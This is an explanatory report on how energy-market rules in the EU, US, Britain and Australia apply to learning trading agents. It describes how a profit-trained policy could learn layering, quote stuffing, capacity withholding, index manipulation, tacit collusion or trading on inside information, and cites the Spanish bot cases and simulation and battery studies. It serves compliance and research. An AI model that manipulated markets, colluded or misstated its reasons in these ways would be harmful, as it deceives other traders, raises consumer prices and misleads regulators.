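FERC's jurisdiction covers physical wholesale sales. Electricity futures, options and swaps come under the Commodity Exchange Act, which the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) enforces, and under the rules of exchanges such as ICE and CME. The example agent's firm would deal with FERC if it sold power into a grid operator's auction, and also with the CFTC if it hedged next month's revenue with a future.

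The division is less clear for fraud and manipulation. CFTC Rule 180.1 prohibits intentional or reckless deception in connection with futures, swaps and physical commodity transactions in interstate commerce, according to a comparison of US, EU and UK rules on Mondaq. The CFTC can therefore pursue deceptive conduct in a physical market, particularly where it affects the price of a derivative.

The two agencies also share data. FERC's *Overview enforcements oversight and surveillance western electricity markets* describes how staff compare firms' physical trading with their potentially larger financial positions. Under a memorandum, the CFTC gives FERC staff part of its data on large traders' power positions. They also have continuous access to all next-day physical trades on ICE at the major western hubs. A firm might train one agent to trade physical power and another to trade futures, without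 giving either the other's positions as an input. FERC staff could still examine both agents' trades together, so the firm's compliance department needs to do the same.

The CFTC has no close equivalent of Article 5a either. In 2020 it withdrew the proposed Regulation AT, which would have imposed risk controls and testing on algorithmic traders. In its place it adopted the Electronic Trading Risk Principles, which require exchanges to have rules and controls against disruption from electronic trading. A firm that trades power futures by algorithm should therefore look in the exchange's rulebook for specific technical requirements.

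### Britain

Great Britain kept the 2011 version of REMIT as "UK REMIT" when it left the EU. Mondaq's comparison describes the divergence between UK and EU law as minimal, which is broadly true of the bans on insider trading and manipulation. The rules on algorithmic trading differ more, because the EU added Article 5a in 2024, after Britain had left, and UK REMIT did not acquire it automatically. EU wholesale rules still apply in Northern Ireland because it shares an electricity market with the Republic of Ireland.

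In Britain, a firm that trades only spot power has no duty like the one in Article 5a to notify the regulator of its algorithms or to test them fully. It must still register with Ofgem, the energy regulator, before it trades, and comply with the ban on market abuse. According to Energy Trading Regulation's *Ofgem open letter on REMIT*, Ofgem considers that a firm can breach this ban without intent, although criminal sanctions require intent. Untested software could therefore put a firm in breach, so it needs to test its agent in Britain too.

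The main document on AI is Ofgem's *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), whose second version dates from 13 May 2026. Ofgem describes the guidance as good practice and encourages the sector to adopt it. The guidance does not propose a British Article 5a. Ofgem considers the existing framework appropriate for governing AI but reserves the right to change its approach. It also warns that AI's role in causing a breach neither excuses nor mitigates the breach. Ofgem's financial penalties can reach 10% of a firm's turnover.

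The pages on pricing and trading are mostly about competition law. Ofgem is concerned that firms could use AI to fix bids, prices or margins, or to exchange sensitive pricing information with competitors. It expects a firm to have an audit trail confirming that it has tested its system for possible breaches, and to explain the system well enough to demonstrate compliance. IT directors and managers can be personally responsible for a breach. These expectations go beyond what most trading desks test for. The developers of the example agent would need to check, for instance, whether it tends to settle into high prices when a similar agent trades against it, and whether a vendor has trained competitors' agents on shared data.

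The guidance also covers the whole life of a system, including change control, record-keeping, internal audit and monitoring for drift (gradual change in the system's behaviour or operating conditions). Firms should apply these measures in proportion to the risk. They may benefit from following recognised technical standards, because Ofgem may take that into account when assessing compliance.

Ofgem states that AI systems "cannot be fully tested, nor completely explained", and gives neural networks and reinforcement learning as examples. In EU law, however, Article 5a requires trading systems to be "fully tested". A firm that runs the same agent in London and Amsterdam has to reconcile the two positions. The best way is probably to distinguish the agent's learned policy from the system around it. Nobody can test a neural network on every possible order book, but the firm can thoroughly test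 that a pre-trade control blocks any order above 12.5 MWh, whatever the policy recommends. Ofgem expects the wider system to contribute much of the overall reliability, because the reliability of the AI component is so hard to determine.

Ofgem's *AI Reg Lab* (2026), which reports findings from a forum on AI in the industry, is stricter about explanation. It advises against relying on a recommendation for major investment decisions if nobody can explain or challenge it, and calls for an auditable record of how AI produced its outputs and how people used them. The advice on explanation fits the decision to let a new policy trade better than it fits a quarter-hour trade, which is not a major investment decision. A person decides whether to let the policy trade and has time to challenge the evidence.

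More guidance may follow. In June 2026 Ofgem asked companies how they check that their AI systems work safely and effectively, and SmartestEnergy's *Ofgem issues call for input on AI* (2026) reports that the request covers trading. The answers will help Ofgem decide whether current approaches are sufficient. A binding duty like Article 5a would require a change in the law, so a firm should check the current text of UK REMIT before assuming that no such duty exists.

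The Financial Conduct Authority supervises power futures under a separate set of rules, which Britain inherited from MiFID II. According to Norton Rose Fulbright's *Algorithmic trading in commodity derivatives*, firms may have to provide information under these rules, including details of system testing and records of orders. A firm whose agent starts trading futures therefore faces much more specific duties in Britain, as it would in the EU.

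### Australia's rules on bids and rebids

Australia's National Electricity Market covers the eastern and southern states. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs it as a series of five-minute auctions. The day before delivery, each generator or battery owner offers quantities in a set of price bands. The prices are then fixed for the day, but the owner can move quantities between bands by submitting a rebid, often until shortly before an auction. If the owner of the example battery had offered 50 MW at $300 and wanted to be surer of selling it, the owner could move the 50 MW to an $80 band.

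AEMO publishes forecasts based on everyone's bids, and other firms use these forecasts to decide whether to start a plant or reduce consumption. A bid that a firm does not expect to keep can therefore mislead the market. Under clause 3.8.22A of the National Electricity Rules, offers, bids and rebids must not be false, misleading or likely to mislead. Each one counts as a representation that the firm will not change it unless the firm becomes aware of a change in the material conditions and circumstances behind it. The representation is false or misleading if the firm does not genuinely intend to honour it or has no reasonable basis for making it.

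This wording replaced an older duty to bid in good faith. The Australian Energy Regulator lost a case under that duty in 2011 against Stanwell, a Queensland generator. The new rule took effect in 2016 and allows a court to infer that a bid was misleading from other evidence, including a pattern of conduct. This suits automated bidding, where the regulator may have thousands of bids to analyse and nobody to question about any one of them. If the example agent offered 50 MW at a low price every morning and withdrew it every afternoon, the pattern could count against the firm even though no employee had planned it.

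A firm must also rebid as soon as practicable after it becomes aware of the change that prompts the rebid. Waiting can be more profitable, because a rebid in the last few minutes leaves competitors no time to respond. If a nearby power station fails at 16:40, a policy trained to maximise profit might learn to wait until 16:58, just before the 17:00 auction, to move its capacity to a higher price. The firm would have trouble arguing that it only became aware of the failure at 16:58 if its software had received the news 18 minutes earlier. Its tests should therefore measure how long the policy takes to rebid after new information arrives.

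With every rebid, the firm must send AEMO a brief, verifiable and specific reason and the time of the event behind it. If it rebids during the five-minute interval or less than 15 minutes before the interval starts, it must also record at the time the material conditions and circumstances, its reasons, when the event happened and when it first became aware of the event. An agent that rebids late for every interval would need 288 of these records a day, so the software has to write them.

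A program with hand-written rules can easily give the reason for a rebid. If it moves capacity when the forecast price exceeds $300, it can report that. A neural network produces a bid without a reason. Its developers could add software that names the input that changed most since the last bid, but that input may not have caused the rebid. They can check by running the network again with that input at its old value. If the network makes the same rebid, the firm has given AEMO a false reason.

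If the firm installs a retrained policy at noon, the agent may rebid at once even though nothing has happened in the market. The firm would find it hard to describe the new policy as a change in the conditions behind the earlier bid. It is safer to let the old policy finish the trading day and use the new one for the next day's offers.

### The four jurisdictions compared

The table covers physical electricity trading. It marks non-binding guidance as advice, and all other entries concern binding rules.

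| Task | European Union | United States | Great Britain | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notify | The firm tells its national regulator, and through the register ACER, that it trades by algorithm | The market behavior rules contain no notification duty for algorithms | The firm registers as a market participant; UK REMIT has no equivalent of the Article 5a notification | The bidding clauses contain no notification duty for algorithms |
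| Test | The firm must have its trading systems "fully tested" | Advice: the firm routinely back-tests and audits AI strategies | Advice: the firm tests in proportion to risk, including for breaches of competition law | The clauses set no test, but the firm needs a reasonable basis for each bid |
| Record | The firm keeps records of its algorithmic trading for five years | The seller keeps pricing data for five years; advice: it also keeps prompts and training instructions | Advice: the firm keeps an audit trail of its checks and a record of the basis of AI decisions | The firm records the circumstances, reasons and times for each late rebid |
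| Explain | The firm describes its strategies, limits, controls and tests if the regulator asks | The seller gives accurate information to FERC, grid operators and market monitors | Advice: the firm can explain the system in proportion to its risk | The firm gives AEMO a specific reason with every rebid |

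## How a learned strategy can become market manipulation

Manipulation can be profitable, so a policy trained to maximise profit may learn to manipulate unless its training or controls prevent it. Spain's regulator has fined firms whose software manipulated an electricity market, but in those cases people chose the strategy. If an agent learns to manipulate without anyone choosing that strategy, whether the firm has broken the law depends on the legal definition of manipulation, which differs between Europe and the US.

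### Manipulation in European and US law

Article 5 of REMIT prohibits market manipulation, which Article 2(2) defines. An order or trade is manipulative if it gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about the supply of, demand for or price of a wholesale energy product. It is also manipulative if it secures the price at an artificial level, unless the trader can show that it had legitimate reasons and followed accepted practice in that market. The definition also covers deceptive devices and the spreading of false information. GRIP's *Enérgya VM Gestión de Energía fined €1m for gas market manipulation* reports that Spain's energy and competition regulator, CNMC, applied the artificial-price provision to a gas trader.

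FERC's Anti-Manipulation Rule, 18 CFR 1c.2, borrows its language from US securities law. It prohibits schemes to defraud, false or misleadingly incomplete statements of material fact, and practices that operate as a fraud or deceit, when used in connection with electricity sales or transmission under FERC's jurisdiction. FERC must also prove scienter, a culpable state of mind, which in its view includes recklessness as well as intent. It does not have to prove that the price became artificial. In April 2026, according to the National Law Review, FERC ordered six affiliated companies to return nearly $410 million and pay a $722 million penalty for what it called a "worthless paper-shuffling scheme".

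Under REMIT, a regulator can start from an order's actual or likely effect on the market. The US rule also requires the regulator to establish what someone knew, intended or recklessly ignored.

### What a policy could learn from profit alone

Layering means placing several orders on one side of the order book to make demand or supply look larger than it is, trading on the other side, and then cancelling the first orders. Suppose the example agent has 12.5 MWh to sell when the highest bid is €118. It posts buy orders for 150 MW at €115 to €117. Other firms' software responds as it would to rising demand and raises its bids to €121. The agent sells at €121, earns €37.50 more than it would have at €118, and cancels its buy orders. If it did this 20 times a day, it would gain about €270,000 a year.

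Whether the policy could learn this depends on how its developers train it. If they replay historical order books, the other traders' orders are fixed, so the agent's buy orders never push up a bid and layering earns nothing. The policy can learn layering only from live trading or from a simulator in which other traders react. Weekly retraining may provide live experience even if the policy is frozen between releases, because the agent's trading records include the market's responses to its orders.

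Quote stuffing means submitting large numbers of orders, changes or cancellations to create uncertainty, slow down other participants or hide a strategy. A policy could learn quote stuffing if it controls how many messages it sends and sending more gets its orders processed sooner. A policy trained in a simulator would learn this only if the simulator reproduced the exchange's processing queue.

Withholding capacity means keeping power off the market to raise the price of the rest. Suppose the firm also owns a gas plant that produces 50 MWh per quarter-hour, and both assets sell in an auction at €120 per MWh. If the battery offers 7.5 MWh instead of 12.5 and the price rises to €135, the battery earns €487.50 less and the plant €750 more. A policy rewarded for their combined profit would learn to withhold the 5 MWh. If it were rewarded only for the battery's profit, it would have no reason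 to do so in this auction unless the energy was worth more later.

That last possibility makes withholding by a battery hard to prove. A gas plant that could run profitably but doesn't needs an explanation, whereas a battery that stays idle at 18:00 may be saving its charge for a better price at 20:00.

A policy could also learn to move a reference price, which other contracts use to set payments. CNMC (2025) fined Enet Energy €1 million for attempted manipulation of the Spanish gas market. Enet had placed large orders that pushed the price down at around 17:30, when the market calculated its reference indices. Suppose the example firm has a contract to buy 500 MWh at an electricity index. Selling 12.5 MWh at €20 below its value costs the firm €250, but if the sale lowers the index by €2, the firm saves €1,000 on the contract. The agent would learn to do this only if its reward included the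 contract.

The evidence for these possibilities is uneven. In simulated electricity auctions, learning agents have raised their bids well above cost, and Australian market data suggest that batteries using shared software hold back capacity. For layering, quote stuffing and index trades, the argument rests on the incentives and on cases where traders have used the same methods deliberately.

### The bots that flooded the Spanish exchange

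In 2022 electricity was often much more expensive in France than in Spain, and traders competed to sell across the border. Trading in the next day's contracts opened at 15:10, but new export capacity usually appeared in the continuous intraday market at around 22:00. The exchange, OMIE, suspended the orders during an evening auction and then reactivated them in order of arrival. A firm whose sell orders arrived first at 15:10 could therefore take the best French bids that night.

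CNMC's *Resolución del procedimiento sancionador incoado a Axpo Iberia S.L* (2024) describes how Axpo pursued that position. Its software flooded OMIE's queue with messages shortly before the opening, so that competitors' orders had to wait and one of its own would be near the front when trading began. In December 2022 it sent more than 20,000 messages in five minutes, only one of which was valid. Each message usually contained the same 24 sell orders, one for each hour of the next day, for a total of about 480,000 orders. From 10 October, when OMIE introduced a minimum time between messages, it rejected 98.2% of Axpo's messages for arriving too soon. OMIE disabled Axpo's trading application on 20 December.

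CNMC found that Axpo knew OMIE would reject the messages. Axpo replied that it had broken the timing rule on only two days, as a legitimate response to its competitors, and that OMIE's timestamps had produced some of the errors. It denied intending to give misleading signals.

CNMC (2024) fined Axpo €1.5 million for giving false or misleading signals about supply. It fined Gesternova €6 million for conduct in the same three months, from 30 September to 30 December 2022, according to ACER's *REMIT breaches* (2024). It also fined Neuro Energía €1,081,502 for conduct from August 2022 to March 2023 (CNMC, 2024). In its report for the first quarter of 2026, ACER still describes all three decisions as subject to appeal.

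People chose this strategy. Neuro coordinated the digital certificates of 34 market participants, according to the regulator's statement in MLex's *Neuro Energía y Gestión fined for market manipulation at Spain-France border* (2024). That coordination takes organisation outside the software. Axpo said in its defence that it had responded to its competitors and sent fewer messages after OMIE warned it. ACER calls the tools "bots" and doesn't mention learning.

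Even so, a learning agent could plausibly find the same strategy by trial and error. Rejected messages cost nothing, at least until OMIE intervened, while first place in the queue could be worth a lot. If power sold for €50 per MWh more in France, selling 50 MW there for one hour would earn an extra €2,500. An agent that earned more as it went from 10 messages to 100 to 1,000 would have no reason to stop. In March 2023, new market rules removed the incentive by ordering the queue by price.

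### An honest mistake as manipulation

CNMC found a deliberate plan in each of the Spanish cases, so those decisions don't settle what happens when nobody meant to mislead. Kinect Energy's erroneous offer in Finland is a better test. The firm blamed human error and lost tens of millions of euros, so a plan to profit seems unlikely.

The Finnish energy regulator nevertheless concluded in December 2025 that the offer had given false or misleading signals about supply and was therefore market manipulation. The proposed fine of €9.25 million is 5.5% of Kinect Energy Sweden's 2023 turnover, and the legal maximum is 10%, or about €17 million, according to ERR's *Soome regulaator nõuab energiafirmalt turumanipulatsiooni eest trahvi*. It is the first fine the regulator has proposed for a REMIT breach, and the case was still before the Finnish Market Court in early 2026, according to ACER.

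Neither ERR's account nor the firm's explanation in Suomenmaa attributes any part of the error to trading software. But the regulator's reasoning would apply to software with little change. If a person's mistaken offer can be manipulation because of the signal it gave, so can an order that a learned policy submitted without anyone's knowledge. If the Market Court decides that REMIT requires some degree of fault, a firm that had properly tested and monitored its learned policy would have a better defence.

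### When nobody intended the strategy

Suppose the example agent starts layering after a Monday retraining, although its developers never asked it to. To compare the two legal positions, suppose also that an identical agent does the same while trading next-day physical power on a US exchange, under FERC's jurisdiction.

The European firm's best defence is that its buy orders were genuine. Anyone who accepted them would have sold it power at €115 to €117, which it could have resold at €121. Many legitimate traders also quote on both sides of the market and routinely cancel orders.

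A regulator would probably look at whether the policy withdraws its buy orders when somebody is about to accept them. A trader who wants the power leaves the orders in place as the price falls towards them. If the policy withdraws them at that point, and also withdraws them as soon as its own sale goes through, they served only to create an appearance of demand. The volume is also suspicious, since the agent bid for 150 MW in a quarter-hour when the battery can take only 50 MW. CNMC defined Axpo's non-genuine orders as ones that Axpo had issued with no intention of executing them. For a learned policy, a regulator could infer the equivalent from the pattern of cancellations without deciding whether a neural network can intend anything.

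Under US law, manipulation requires a human state of mind (scienter), and FERC's enforcement staff do not accept AI as "a pathway around the scienter element". Baker Botts takes this to mean that FERC will attribute manipulative trading to the company, and possibly to individual traders, even if the AI directed the trades. But attributing a trade to a company doesn't establish what anyone there knew, so staff will look at how people trained and monitored the system. Firms whose agents placed identical orders could therefore face different outcomes. The table shows the likely results, which are not drawn from decided cases.

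| What people at the firm did | REMIT | FERC's rule |
|---|---|---|
| They had tested for layering, received an alert and stopped the policy within an hour | Breach if the orders gave misleading signals; strong grounds for a lower fine or none | Probably no scienter |
| They had no test or alert for layering and heard of it from the exchange three weeks later | Breach, and probably a breach of the Article 5a duties on testing and monitoring | Depends on whether the failure to look was reckless |
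| The head of the desk saw an alert on Tuesday and left the policy running because profits had risen | Breach, with knowledge as an aggravating factor | Scienter, from Tuesday at the latest |
| A developer had rewarded the policy for moving the price with orders that it later cancelled | Breach, with intent as an aggravating factor | Scienter from the start |

The two laws differ most when a firm has not monitored its agent. If US law required actual knowledge, a firm could protect itself by not monitoring, but the law also covers recklessness, which limits this protection. Since FERC staff published their advice in November 2026, a firm would also find it harder to argue that it was unaware of the risk. A court would have to decide on the facts how much ignorance amounts to recklessness.

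REMIT's approach also has a drawback. It can make a careful firm liable for behaviour that no reasonable test would have caught, and a regulator can then show leniency only by reducing the fine or deciding not to pursue the case. Still, it puts the loss on the firm that chose to use the agent and kept the profit, and it gives the firm no reason to avoid finding out what the agent does. Intent matters under REMIT for attempted manipulation, which Article 2(3) defines by the trader's intention. If the agent's layering failed and was never likely to mislead anyone, the regulator would have much the same difficulty proving intent as FERC.

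### Collusion between learning agents

A policy can also raise prices without misleading anyone. In tacit collusion, competitors keep prices high without an agreement because each expects that undercutting the others would start a price war and leave it worse off. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (Seredyński and Tsaousoglou, 2026) tests whether learning agents could come to collude this way in a simulated electricity auction. It builds on a 2020 experiment by Calvano and colleagues, in which pricing algorithms learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating.

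The simulated market has seven locations and four generators with a combined capacity of 157 MW. Demand is fixed at 66, 85 or 96 MW, depending on the scenario, so there is always plenty of spare capacity. Each generator has a constant cost per MWh, but its agent may submit a rising price curve,

$$b(q) = c + \beta \frac{q}{Q}$$

where c is its true cost, q its output, Q its capacity and β a number from 0 to 4,000 that the agent chooses in every round. With a cost of €20 and a β of 80, for example, it asks €60 for output at half its capacity. After each auction the agent sees its own output and profit and the price at every location, but not the other agents' bids.

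The researchers trained the agents for 100,000 rounds in each of 18 scenarios, which combined three levels of demand, three degrees of cost difference, and a grid with or without binding line limits. Prices rose modestly above the competitive level without binding limits and much more with them, especially when demand was high and costs were similar. These larger increases are not by themselves evidence of collusion, because a generator on the importing side of a full power line can charge more whatever its competitors do.

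To separate collusion from this kind of market power, Seredyński and Tsaousoglou forced one agent to maximise its immediate profit in three selected grid scenarios and watched how the others responded. In both low-demand scenarios, competitors cut their bids, which reduced the deviating agent's profit, and later raised them again. This looks like punishment followed by forgiveness. Competitors did not respond this way in the medium-demand scenario.

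In another test, each agent in turn switched to the bid that would earn it the most immediate profit. In the low-demand scenarios, the first deviations were profitable, but profits then fell, generally below what the learned policies had earned, as one would expect if the agents had been avoiding a price war. The medium-demand scenario again did not show this pattern, and the researchers attribute its high prices to market power alone.

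The remaining test is less convincing. The researchers retrained the agents with almost no memory and little weight on future profit, expecting more competitive bids, but the bids didn't systematically fall. The punishment did disappear, and the researchers count this as support for collusion. But an agent that cannot remember a deviation can hardly punish it. The result shows that the punishment depended on memory and long-term incentives, but not that the threat of punishment kept prices high. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou accept that market power explains part of the high prices even in the two low-demand scenarios, and they describe their results as an alarm bell, not as conclusive.

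The researchers picked the three scenarios from 18 as the most suspicious and informative, so the two-in-three result also does not measure how often collusion occurs.

### How far the experiment carries over to real markets

One objection is the length of the training. At one auction a day, 100,000 rounds would take 274 years. Even with a new round every quarter-hour, agents would need almost three years, during which demand, fuel prices and competitors would change. Firms can avoid the wait by training in a simulator, but then each agent learns against simulated competitors. This experiment doesn't show whether agents that learned separately would still collude when they met in a real market.

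The market is also very simple. Demand, costs and the grid never change within a scenario, so a drop in price is likely to come from a competitor's bid, whereas in a real market it might come from the wind. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou answer a related objection, that their agents choose only one number. They point out that this restriction makes collusion harder for the agents to find, and that agents with more freedom could still use the same strategies. The reply is fair, but it doesn't address the unchanging conditions, which they say helped the policies to settle.

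The four agents also use the same learning algorithm and settings. During training, the component that evaluates their bids may use information from the whole market, which competing firms would not normally share. After training, each agent bids alone without communicating with the others, but the training may have made coordination easier to learn.

However, collusion may not need identical learners. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025), a study of pricing algorithms in general, discusses "adversarial collusion", in which one participant exploits regularities in its competitors' algorithms and raises profits for everyone. A firm could do this with a single capable agent. Assuming similar software is also more realistic than it sounds, because many firms buy their bidding software from the same few suppliers.

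### Australian batteries with the same software supplier

In *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, Eschenbaum (2026) used real bids from Australia's National Electricity Market to examine whether a battery gives up profit of its own to protect other firms' batteries that use the same software. Two products, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, operate two-thirds of the market's battery capacity for which the software supplier is known.

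Eschenbaum first estimated what each battery's stored energy would be worth later, which deals with the problem that an idle battery may only be waiting for a better price. The next step was to take capacity that a battery had priced too high to sell, move 10%, 25% or 50% of it down to the price band where the market cleared, and recalculate the auction. A battery's actual bid makes sense if, on average, such changes would not have improved

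$$\Delta\Pi_{\text{owner}} + \lambda\,\Delta\Pi_{\text{others}}$$

where the first term is the change in the owner's profit, the second is the change for other owners' batteries on the same software, and λ is the weight that the bidding gives to those others. Suppose a change would earn the owner $100 and cost the others $140. A purely self-interested owner, with λ at 0, should make it. With λ at 1 the total is minus $40, and leaving the bid alone makes sense.

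The test covered 46,677 such changes in the energy market during evening peaks, for 12 Tesla and 7 Fluence batteries. When a supplier's software ran roughly 30% to 70% of the battery capacity priced near the clearing price, the estimate of λ was at least 0.75 and mostly 1. Below 30%, the test found no sign of the effect. Eschenbaum puts the cost to consumers at about A$5.5 million a year. This is small for a national market, but the calculation changes only one owner's bids at a time, and the battery fleet is growing quickly.

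Eschenbaum tested whether batteries on the same software merely happened to lose money whenever prices fell, using 500 artificial groups of batteries on different software, matched by number and capacity. None explained the bids as well as the real groups did. Hidden costs, such as private contracts, are harder to rule out. In most cases they would have to be implausibly large to explain the bids, but the result is weak for Fluence at a share of 30% to 40%. There, a hidden cost of A$8 per MWh would be enough, and the estimated value of stored energy can vary by about A$11 in the sensitivity checks.

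The study is good evidence that shared software can weaken competition between its users, but not that independent agents learned to collude. Bids alone cannot show whether engineers designed the software to treat the batteries as one fleet or whether the effect arose unplanned from a shared model. A firm that uses such software can at least ask its supplier whose profits the software maximises.

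### Whether competition law applies without an agreement

Competition law mostly doesn't prohibit tacit collusion. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms and "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate instead of competing. The EU's Court of Justice has long accepted that a firm may adapt intelligently to what its competitors do. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act requires a contract, combination or conspiracy, and parallel pricing alone is not enough. Four firms whose agents had independently learned to keep prices high, as in the simulation, would have a strong defence under either provision. The EU's separate ban on abuse of a dominant position can apply to several firms that are dominant together, but a competition authority would have to prove both the joint dominance and an abuse.

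Energy law might apply more widely in Europe. REMIT's ban on securing an artificial price applies to a single firm and requires no agreement, so a regulator could try to use it against an agent that punishes competitors for low prices. The regulator would have to show that the price was artificial and not just high, which the simulation suggests is difficult wherever the grid is congested. FERC's rule is harder to apply because an openly high bid doesn't normally deceive anyone. US grid operators deal with such bids mainly through their tariffs, which let them replace some offers with lower, cost-based ones.

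The legal position changes when firms share a supplier, because they can coordinate through it without speaking to each other. If battery owners know that their software avoids undercutting its other users, and keep using it for that reason, an authority could argue that they have joined a concerted practice. An email from an owner asking the supplier to keep that feature on would be strong evidence.

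## Inside information, public disclosure and transaction reports

An insider trades on a fact that other traders do not yet know. A firm that owns power stations often learns such facts, and its agent may receive them automatically through a data feed. REMIT prohibits the firm from trading on them and usually requires it to publish them. Separately, exchanges report the firm's orders and trades to ACER, and from 29 October 2027 the reports will identify the algorithm behind each order.

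### An outage as inside information

Under Article 2(1) of REMIT, inside information is precise, non-public information that relates directly or indirectly to a wholesale energy product and would probably affect the product's price significantly if it became public. Suppose the example agent's firm also owns a 200 MW gas plant, which fails at 16:40 and will stay off all evening. The failure is a precise fact that only the firm knows, and the loss of 200 MW could well raise evening prices.

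How large an outage must be to count as inside information depends on the market. In a 2022 study, Nord Pool suggested a threshold of 100 MW for the Nordic and Baltic countries. A failure of the 50 MW battery would not normally meet that threshold, but even an outage much smaller than 100 MW can move prices when supply is tight. A step in a long process, such as a preliminary decision to close a plant, can be inside information in its own right. A firm's own trading plans do not count as inside information.

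Article 3 prohibits anyone with inside information from trading on it, using it to cancel or amend an earlier order, using it to recommend a trade, or passing it on outside the normal course of their work. Suppose the agent can buy power for 18:00 at €122 per MWh, and the price will rise to €150 once the news about the gas plant is public. Buying the plant's missing 50 MWh before then would save the firm €1,400 for that quarter-hour, at the expense of sellers who did not know.

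Article 4 requires the firm to publish the outage on an inside information platform, a website that carries such messages for the whole market. ACER interprets this in its guidance as publishing as soon as possible, normally within an hour. ACER has revised its instructions for these messages, covering matters such as overlapping outages, and gave firms until December 2026 to follow them. A firm may delay publication in exceptional cases to protect a legitimate interest. It must then keep the information confidential, avoid misleading the public, make no trading decisions based on it, and explain the delay to ACER and the national regulator.

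A narrow exemption covers a producer that trades solely to cover the immediate physical loss from an unplanned outage. It applies only if the producer could not otherwise meet its contracts or has agreed the trades with the grid operator. The producer must report the trades and still publish the outage. Nord Pool considers it unclear when a firm can safely rely on this exemption. Relying on it is riskier with a learning agent, because a policy that maximises profit might buy 80 MWh when the plant's loss is only 50 MWh. It is usually better to publish the outage before trading.

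### How the agent could learn of it

The most obvious way for inside information to reach a trading agent is through the firm's maintenance schedule. A price forecast that uses this schedule may reflect outages that have not been publicly disclosed. Live plant data can also reveal such outages. Nord Pool warns that even a safety alert that compares bids with a plant's available capacity may draw on inside information, because the capacity figure may reflect an undisclosed outage.

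The information can also reach the agent indirectly. If one of the agent's inputs is the firm's net position, and this drops by 200 MW when the gas plant fails, the agent will start buying even though it receives no data from the plant itself. It is safer to suspend the agent in the affected products for the few minutes until the firm has published the outage. If the firm instead withheld such changes from the agent until publication, the agent would be trading on a wrong figure for what the firm can deliver.

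Retraining can also teach the policy to trade on outages before the market knows about them. Suppose the outage began at 16:40 and the firm published it at 17:10, but the training data show it from 16:40. For those 30 minutes, the data make it look profitable to buy when the plant's output drops, so the policy learns to do the same in the next outage. Developers can prevent this by recording each outage in the training data from the time of publication. They can still train on the outage because it is public by the time of retraining.

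Plans for future outages are harder to handle. If developers train the policy in a simulator that includes an unpublished plan to close the plant next month, the policy may learn to expect higher prices that month. Nobody can reliably remove that one fact from a trained neural network. The firm would have to use an earlier policy, trained without the plan, until it publishes the closure.

### When the traders know and the agent does not

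Suppose an engineer at the gas plant gives a trader inside information by phone. Nord Pool's report recommends that a trader in this position leave the trading floor immediately and contact compliance. Meanwhile, the agent, which has no data from the plant, continues to trade.

The report says it is "natural to assume" that an algorithm does not use information that it does not take into account. This is the industry's reading of the ban on trading on inside information, and a firm would still have to prove that the information never reached the agent. The report therefore recommends that firms document each algorithm's inputs and decide in advance what to do when they hold inside information that an algorithm does not take into account.

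If the firm lets the agent run, nobody who knows about the outage should be able to change its limits, restart it or switch it to another policy. Someone who does not know about the outage must monitor the agent and have access to the kill function. If nobody is left who can do this, as may happen in a small firm, the firm should stop the agent.

Stopping the agent also carries a risk. A kill function withdraws all unexecuted orders, which may include an offer to sell power for 18:00 at €122. Withdrawing that offer because the outage will raise the price could itself be insider trading, since Article 3 covers cancellations. Nord Pool's report describes a suspend function, which stops new orders but leaves existing ones in the market. This suits the situation better, unless the firm has to withdraw its orders because the agent is malfunctioning.

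To prove later that the agent did not use the information, the firm needs a log of the agent's inputs, a record of who knew about the outage and when, and the time of publication. If the policy is frozen, the firm can also rerun the same version on the logged inputs. If the orders match, the inputs explain them and no one intervened, which is evidence a human trader cannot offer. But the orders would also match if information about the outage had reached the agent through the net position, so the firm still has to show that none of the inputs contained it.

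Automation can help prevent insider trading. Nord Pool's report lists algorithms as one way for companies that trade on behalf of several power producers to stop one client's inside information from influencing trades for another. This works if each client's agent receives only that client's data, but is much less convincing if the company trains one policy on all clients' data.

### When a firm must publish its own mistake

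An erroneous order can also be inside information, because other traders would want to know that a firm has sold power by mistake and may have to buy it back. Nord Pool's report compares two firms that each offer 500 MW too much in the day-ahead auction. The first asks €30 per MWh and the auction clears at €40, so it sells the extra 500 MW by mistake. News of the error could move intraday prices, so the firm may well have to publish it. The second asks €250 per MWh and the auction clears at €50, so it doesn't sell the extra power and probably has nothing to publish.

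News of an error can affect only products that are still open for trading, so an error the firm discovers a year later is unlikely to be inside information.

The message should state the volume that the firm wrongly bought or sold, the market and the delivery periods. It need not reveal how the firm will correct its position, because that is a trading plan. After publishing the message, the firm can correct the position without risking insider trading. The firm can still face a manipulation case over the error, whether or not it had to disclose it.

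A learning agent may try to correct a mistake before the firm has published it. Suppose a faulty limit lets the example agent sell 500 MW instead of 50 MW for delivery from 18:00 to 18:15. Its inputs show sales of 125 MWh from a battery that can deliver 12.5 MWh in that period, and a well-trained policy will start buying back the difference at once. If the error is inside information, those purchases could be insider trading. The firm should therefore suspend the agent in that product and publish the error before buying back the power. A prepared message template, which Nord Pool's report recommends, saves time when delivery is an hour away.

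### What exchanges report to ACER

Article 8 of REMIT requires firms to report their transactions to ACER. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/256* (2026), which took effect in stages from 29 April 2026, sets out the details. When a firm trades on an exchange, the exchange reports on the firm's behalf through an intermediary, and the firm must not report the same data itself.

The exchange has two working days to report each order, amendment, cancellation and trade. ACER can therefore see the example agent's sale of 20 MW and the offer, price cut and cancellation around it. For auctions in which bids are not publicly visible, the exchange reports only the final orders and trades. From 29 April 2028, grid operators will also report imbalances for each firm responsible for balancing, so ACER will be able to compare what a firm traded with what it delivered.

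Firms disagree with ACER about who should check these reports. Eurelectric, the European electricity industry's association, objects in its *ACER 1st wave consultation on REMIT Implementing Regulation technical guidance* (2026) to making firms responsible for the exchanges' reports when the firms lack access to the order-book data. The regulation partly meets this objection by relieving firms of responsibility for failures attributable to a third party and letting them ask the exchange for continuous access to the data it has reported about them. A firm with a learning agent should ask for this access anyway, because comparing the exchange's data with the agent's log is an easy way to find gaps in the log.

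### The algorithm identifier

From 29 October 2027, the report on an order or trade must include the "identification code of the algorithm used for the placing or conclusion of the transaction". A separate field holds the trader's login or account. If the exchange does not already have the code, the firm must supply it by the reporting deadline. According to ACER's *Open letter on the implications of Regulation (EU) 2026/256 on data reporting* (2026), the exchange must keep the code for five years. The firm does not have to keep it, but ACER notes that it may benefit from doing so, since it is responsible for the code's accuracy.

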